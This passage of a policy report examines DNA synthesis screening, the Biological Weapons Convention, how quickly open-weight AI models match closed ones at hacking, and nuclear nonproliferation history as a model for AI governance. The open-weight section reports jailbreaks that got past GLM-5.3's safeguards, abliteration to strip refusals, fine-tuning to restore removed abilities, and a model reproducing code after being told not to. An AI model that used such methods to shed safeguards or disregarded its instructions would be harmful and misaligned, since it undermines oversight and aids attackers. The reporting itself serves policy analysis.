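Comparison with known sequences might miss a redesigned toxin, because two proteins with quite different sequences can do the same thing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of the variants passed. The researchers then worked with the suppliers on software patches, after which the systems caught 97 per cent of the variants judged most dangerous, as Donlon reported for the trade site GlobalSpec.

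The remaining 3 per cent does not measure how many working toxins would get through. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic, and an attacker would also have to get past the customer check. The speed of the repair matters more for a regime. The design software was already public and nobody could have recalled it, but the defenders only had to update the systems of a limited number of companies. Defenders against botnets rarely have this advantage, because the weak devices belong to millions of people.

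Nucleic acid screening was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed they could build poliovirus chemically. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s. The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

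NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out what the new policy requires. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers have to:

- screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
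- verify their customers
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about 25 years after the poliovirus experiment.

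The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can skip screening and undercut those who pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, gives further objections from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about short sequences and about orders split among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money for its new duties. All three still regard screening as useful.

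Technical change is also weakening the chokepoint. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new ways of assembling DNA, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless suppliers patch them. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the novice trial. They aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. But they say screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, and they are starting a programme on other chokepoints, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens.

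Congress could close the gap for private buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House also has a bill. Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, signed the open letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI published its analysis in mid-November.

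American rules do not bind suppliers abroad. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reports that the European Commission has put screening into its proposed biotechnology law, and that Britain and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. That seems plausible for companies with many American customers, but it would do little about a small supplier with none.

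### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, already bars its member states from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons themselves. Unlike the nuclear regime, it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but violated it on a large scale. It secretly expanded its weapons programme during the 1970s, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme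 only in 1992. It had employed tens of thousands of people, which helps to explain how it overcame technical obstacles that later stopped Aum. AI would be most dangerous if it let a small group do without much of that workforce.

From 1995 the member states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work at risk. The first objection is serious, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so a clean inspection proves little. But without the protocol, states still have no routine way to resolve a suspicion like the one about Sverdlovsk. AI models would be hard to inspect for a similar reason, since a model that can help design a vaccine may also help design a pathogen.

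States are now trying again to strengthen the Convention. A working group is due to give a 2027 review conference its recommendations on seven subjects, one of which is compliance and verification. At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on a body to review developments in science and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates remained divided over transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. After that session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report.

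## How fast open-weight models catch up

To have a regime in force before a dangerous capability spreads, governments need to know how soon an open-weight model will match a new closed one. Most measurements made in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months for hacking, but there is much less evidence for biology.

### How a capability reaches open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models can match an existing capability by training independently at a lower cost, by using methods that others have published, or by distillation. Most developers probably combine these, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed.

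Independent training gets cheaper because chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing. Developers who follow also know that the result is achievable, so they waste less money on dead ends. They may not even need a new base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2 from June. Z.ai attributed all the gains to more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and to artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A regime that watched only for very large new training runs might miss such an improvement.

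Some developers publish their methods along with their weights. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). Moonshot claims the model's new design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. If other developers could get the same gain, they would need only about 40 per cent of the compute for a similar result.

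Distillation has caused the most political conflict. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Critics did not dispute the figures but replied that American developers had themselves trained models on other people's writing without permission. The figures come from a competitor and do not show how much the copying helped the three companies. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, yet AISI chose its next large model for testing as a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Either DeepSeek did not depend much on Claude, or a small number of well-chosen exchanges is enough.

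A developer using distillation can copy only what appears in the original model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did much worse on hacking than its scores on popular benchmarks suggest. The public versions of American models block many requests for help with attacks, so anyone copying their answers would collect few good examples. If this is the reason, model safeguards also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other models. But Moonshot may instead have spent less on training its model to hack.

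### Falling costs and large budgets

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is $100 million divided by *g* to the power *t*. It reaches $1 million when *t* = ln 100 / ln *g*:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until the cost is $1 million | Cost after seven months |
|---|---|---|
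| 3 times | 4.2 years | $53 million |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | $35 million |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | $20 million |

Open-weight models arrive much sooner than the middle column suggests, because the companies that train them have far more than $1 million to spend. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company of that size can pay the prices in the last column and can start work before the leading developer has released anything.

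This suggests that S, the date when unsupervised actors can use a capability, currently depends more on decisions to release weights than on the falling cost of training. If every developer with tens of millions of dollars to spend kept its weights private, a group with $1 million would have to wait 20 months to four years to train an equivalent model, though theft, a leak or distillation could shorten the wait. When one of those developers publishes its weights, the group has the capability immediately. A regime aimed at releases would therefore have to cover only a modest number of companies, but it would need all of them, and many of the most important are in China.

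### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed public study of the lag in hacking ability. It compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first part of the study consisted of 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or breaking a code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

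AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when new.

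AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network, which must have been more than seven months. The evidence that the lag is narrowing is fairly limited, since it rests on two models in 2026 and internal tests from 2025.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through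 other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. Cheap attempts help someone scanning thousands of poorly protected machines, but they help less where the model never gets past a particular step.

AISI gives several reasons for caution. It did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It regards the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer network tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well there might fail against a company with a competent security team. The study also did not cover biology or any danger other than hacking.

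AISI also did not claim to know whether open-weight models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

CAISI reached similar conclusions about hacking but found a longer lag when it included other abilities. Its July report found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

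| Open-weight model | Tester and abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, several kinds of ability | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
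| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |

The choice of test explains much of the difference. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a test of school competition mathematics and Mythos Preview scored 99.5, because the test is too easy to separate them. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 was 14 points behind Mythos Preview. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and has not published, it was 38 points behind. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that test is harder, or because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test it could not have been trained on. The security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being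 told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The lowest well-known estimate of the average lag of open-weight models is about three months, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2025 using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Familiar tests may also help to explain why this estimate is so low. In the same year, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for hacking alone. An average over general abilities is therefore a poor guide to any one dangerous ability, which may spread earlier or later than the rest.

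CAISI also combines its results differently, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. This lets it compare models that were not all evaluated on the same tests, and it puts them on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. AISI simply finds the older closed model with the most similar score. Either method's estimate can shift by a month or two if a slightly different model is the closest match.

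All of these lags are measured from one release to another, which tends to make them too short. The lag grows between open-weight releases. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a five-month-old closed model on the narrow tasks when it came out, but that closed model was almost seven months old by the time GLM-5.2 replaced V4-Pro as the leading open-weight model. A defender who plans around the release-day figure is planning for the shortest lag. Developers also have closed models before customers can use them. Measured from F, when the developer first has the capability, the lag is longer by the weeks or months the developer kept the model to itself. That extra time helps defenders only if the developer tells them what is coming.

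### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Governments can therefore assess at least some models, even those from a rival country, before the public can download them, though neither institute could have stopped this release.

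The institutes used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built around 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit (a working attack on the flaw). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 for the leading American models, which the institutes ran without their outer safeguards. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

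Kimi K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. The Decoder reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and that it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. That success rate may be good enough for a criminal, who can try again elsewhere. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could break into small, weakly defended company networks on its own if it was given a way in and told to attack.

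GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported that it could build complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview could. The comparison matters because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders to give them a head start. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance.

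Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but it also has a commercial reason not to praise a cheaper rival. Two government bodies partly support its finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, as The Straits Times reported. GLM-5.3 was released in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview had scored about 2.7 times as high as that predecessor on ExploitBench.

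Between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open-weight model seems to have matched it at building exploits. The evidence does not extend to long attacks on whole networks. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar though not identical assessment.

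The ability to build exploits is valuable on its own, because many attackers rely on known flaws that owners have not yet patched. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known vulnerabilities, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Users can also permanently remove most refusals with abliteration, which alters the weights responsible for refusing and leaves most other abilities intact.

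Such rapid change makes it hard to time a regime. In July, the strongest open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested could not take full control of the target in any ExploitBench task. By the end of August, another open-weight model could do so in at least one. It was made by further training a base model that had been public since June. A government that waited for the average lag to shrink before acting would have had almost no warning.

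### Kimi K3.1 Pro and voluntary restraint

Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the lag themselves by holding back dangerous abilities. Z.ai made a small attempt at this with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. The released model did not refuse any of Irregular's offensive tasks.

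Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company removed hacking data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, though Moonshot may have planned the change earlier. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's hacking ability frank and unusual for a product launch.

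On Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The restricted model failed twice as often, which would inconvenience an attacker, but it still solved about nine-tenths as many problems and was better at hacking than Kimi K3.

Leaving out hacking data does not seem to have made Moonshot's K3.1 Pro much worse at programming. In the company's own tests, the model scored 65.7 per cent on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below the 66.4 per cent of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. More developers may be willing to leave out such data if their models remain as good at ordinary programming. But the same programming skill probably explains why K3.1 Pro remained so good at hacking, since anyone who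 can read and write complex software already has much of the skill needed to find faults in it.

Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, as it had promised, so anyone can now run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a test of it by mid-November. Outsiders can check its score on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, but not how much ability Moonshot removed, because the company has published neither its internal test nor the unrestricted version.

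The scores published with the release suggest that Moonshot kept to its stated aim but still moved open-weight models forward. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces a table, apparently Moonshot's, in which K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, below three leading closed models (83 to 100) but well above GLM-5.3 (54.4). The order is the same on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench was 57.2, so K3.1 Pro may be better than Mythos Preview even after the filtering. However, the two testers used different set-ups, and nobody has published a direct comparison.

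Someone could also try to restore the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning restored some of the abilities that the developers of the biological model Evo 2 had removed. Hacking may be easier to restore than virology, because exploits and explanations of them are widely available online and a computer can immediately check whether an attack works. The model's size offers some protection. Even compressed, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 H100 chips to hold, and fine-tuning would require more. A state or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many.

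Moonshot's filtering covered only hacking. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark in the same table, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6, GLM-5.3 79.6 and the three closed models between 78.9 and 81.9. General biology scores are weak evidence of how much a model could help with weapons, but these show no sign of a several-month lag in biology.

One company's restraint also does little if its competitors do not follow. A recent model from DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, scored 85.7 per cent on the internal test that Moonshot used to show the effect of its filtering, higher than the restricted K3.1 Pro. Attackers can download whichever model best suits their purpose, so the least careful developer near the frontier largely determines what they can use. A common rule for all open-weight developers could change that.

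## How the nuclear nonproliferation regime was built

People who propose a common rule for AI often model it on the nuclear nonproliferation regime. Governments needed 25 years from the first atomic test to bring that regime's main treaty into force, and another 27 to agree on inspections designed to find secret sites. They had that much time because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make and that inspectors can weigh.

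### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. A panel led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, control the plants that could make material for bombs, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that the panel relied on control of uranium instead of secrecy because nobody can make a bomb without uranium, however much they know. The Department of State published the proposal as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), with a foreword that presented it as "a place to begin".

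Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it had the United States begin destroying its bombs only after the plan was in operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's proposal that December, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

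Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Soviet bomb programme was already under way. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Oppenheimer thought the American government shared the blame, because it had relied on UN meetings instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

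The plan also depended on the mistaken belief that uranium ore was rare. By the 1950s the ore had proved much more abundant, and nobody could have controlled every mine. Later controls focused on enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which require specialised plants.

### Treaty, suppliers and stronger inspections

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest scheme in 1953. Under Atoms for Peace, countries would receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. His proposal led to the creation of the IAEA in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear material but does not own it.

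In 1958, Ireland asked the UN to consider a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT opened for signature ten years later and took effect in 1970. China and France, which both had nuclear weapons by then, did not join until 1992, so the treaty operated for more than two decades without two of the five nuclear powers it recognised.

Two shocks led governments to tighten the rules. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Then, after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had belonged to the treaty since 1969, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at a site that the IAEA visited regularly, but its inspectors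 had been checking only the material Iraq declared.

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority from each state. The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, though states can still decline to sign it.

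| Year | Step | Years since first test | States that had tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan fails | 1 | 1 |
| 1957 | IAEA founded | 12 | 3 |
| 1968 | NPT opens for signature | 23 | 5 |
| 1970 | NPT in force | 25 | 5 |
| 1975 | Nuclear suppliers begin meeting | 30 | 6 |
| 1997 | Additional Protocol | 52 | 6 |

Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel, the other nuclear-armed state, has never acknowledged a test. Even before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the number of nuclear powers grew by only about one every five years. Governments could learn from each failure to prevent proliferation while most countries were still far from a bomb.

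### The bargain behind the treaty

The NPT divides its members into two groups. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to use civilian nuclear technology and to receive help with it from countries that already have it. Nuclear-armed allies also promised to protect many of these countries, which made it easier for them to do without a bomb of their own.

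The offer of civilian nuclear technology gave states without a bomb one of their main reasons to join the regime, but it also carried a risk, as India showed. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that some critics think this policy led states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have developed.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it protected their advantage as nuclear powers without requiring either to give up a weapon. The Soviet government particularly wanted to keep nuclear arms away from West Germany, and the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, which would have given West Germans a part in operating the missiles. The Americans feared losing control of a crisis that a smaller ally had started. After China's first nuclear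 test in 1964, both governments thought further spread was more likely.

Trager generalises from such cases that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." The Baruch Plan would have limited the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas the NPT mostly limited other countries. The two governments cooperated on the NPT despite their rivalry, and this pattern has continued. At the treaty's 2026 review conference, the five recognised nuclear powers jointly removed specific disarmament commitments from the draft, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

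### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Inspection resembles an audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and the IAEA compares the records with what is there. For each plant, over a set period:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The answer should be zero, but measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent. An apparent loss of 80 kilograms might be measurement error, though it would be enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and environmental samples. They have to watch for tricks such as false shipping records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

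A loss of nuclear material matters when it reaches a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for waste in production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235).

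How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume the state has already built the necessary plants and made the rest of the weapon. The last column gives the agency's traditional goals for detecting a loss.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
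| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, then, a well-prepared state could finish the parts before the next monthly check. The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures should be about one-eighth as large, or roughly 1 kilogram for plutonium. The official thresholds are partly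 a compromise between how much material a bomb physically requires and how much inspection members will pay for.

Nuclear inspections do not apply equally to all countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear powers the IAEA checked only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, its agreements cover only particular items. The countries with the most dangerous programmes therefore accept the least inspection. An AI agreement meant to restrain frontier development in the leading countries that sign it would have to impose more on them than this.

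### What the regime prevented and what it did not

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By that year six states had tested a nuclear device, and Israel is widely believed to have had weapons as well. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

Some countries abandoned nuclear weapons or the effort to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Sweden, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions, as did South Korea and Taiwan under American pressure. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia during the 1990s.

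It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Most states might have decided against nuclear weapons anyway, and in South Korea and Taiwan the decisive influence was an ally they depended on for defence. The treaty probably helped by letting neighbours check that none of them was secretly building a bomb. Ukraine gave up the warheads after receiving security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded, which may make other governments more cautious about doing the same.

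North Korea is the regime's clearest failure. It joined the NPT in 1985, and by 1992 inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection worked, giving governments 14 years' warning of the test, but neither negotiations nor sanctions stopped the programme. The IAEA now has no access to the country and monitors it from a distance. In June 2025 it judged that a reactor at Yongbyon was probably still running, according to UN News (2025).

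Iran's case shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of a nuclear programme. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its material. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting on 19 November. The uranium has gone unchecked for about 17 months, while the IAEA's goal is to detect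 any diversion within one month. The bombing has probably made it harder for Iran to turn the uranium into a weapon, but it also ended the inspections that would show whether Iran was trying to.

Iran could also leave the treaty legally, with three months' notice. A senior member of its parliament has promised to pass an exit bill quickly if the leadership decides to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. The same article says Russia does not want Iran to leave, so Russia and the United States still seem to share an interest in keeping countries in the treaty.

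The disarmament side of the bargain is in trouble too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, 2026). In May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but that nuclear powers should not expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own. The treaty still has 191 members, all of whom remain bound by it despite the failed conference.

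### How far the analogy with AI holds

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and the article argues that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents.

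The history of uranium partly answers this objection. Uranium ore was also too common to control, but the regime still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting the equipment that processes it. Restricting chip-making machines might work similarly as long as they are hard to replace. Chips can also be counted, because they can't be copied the way software can.

Accounting does not work for model weights, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. An inspector comparing the records with the stock would find nothing missing, whereas a store that lost 8 kilograms of plutonium would be 8 kilograms short. The equivalent of conversion time is also very short. Someone with suitable hardware ready could have copied weights running within hours, so even a daily inspection might come too late. Periodic checks are better suited to large training runs, which can last for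 months.

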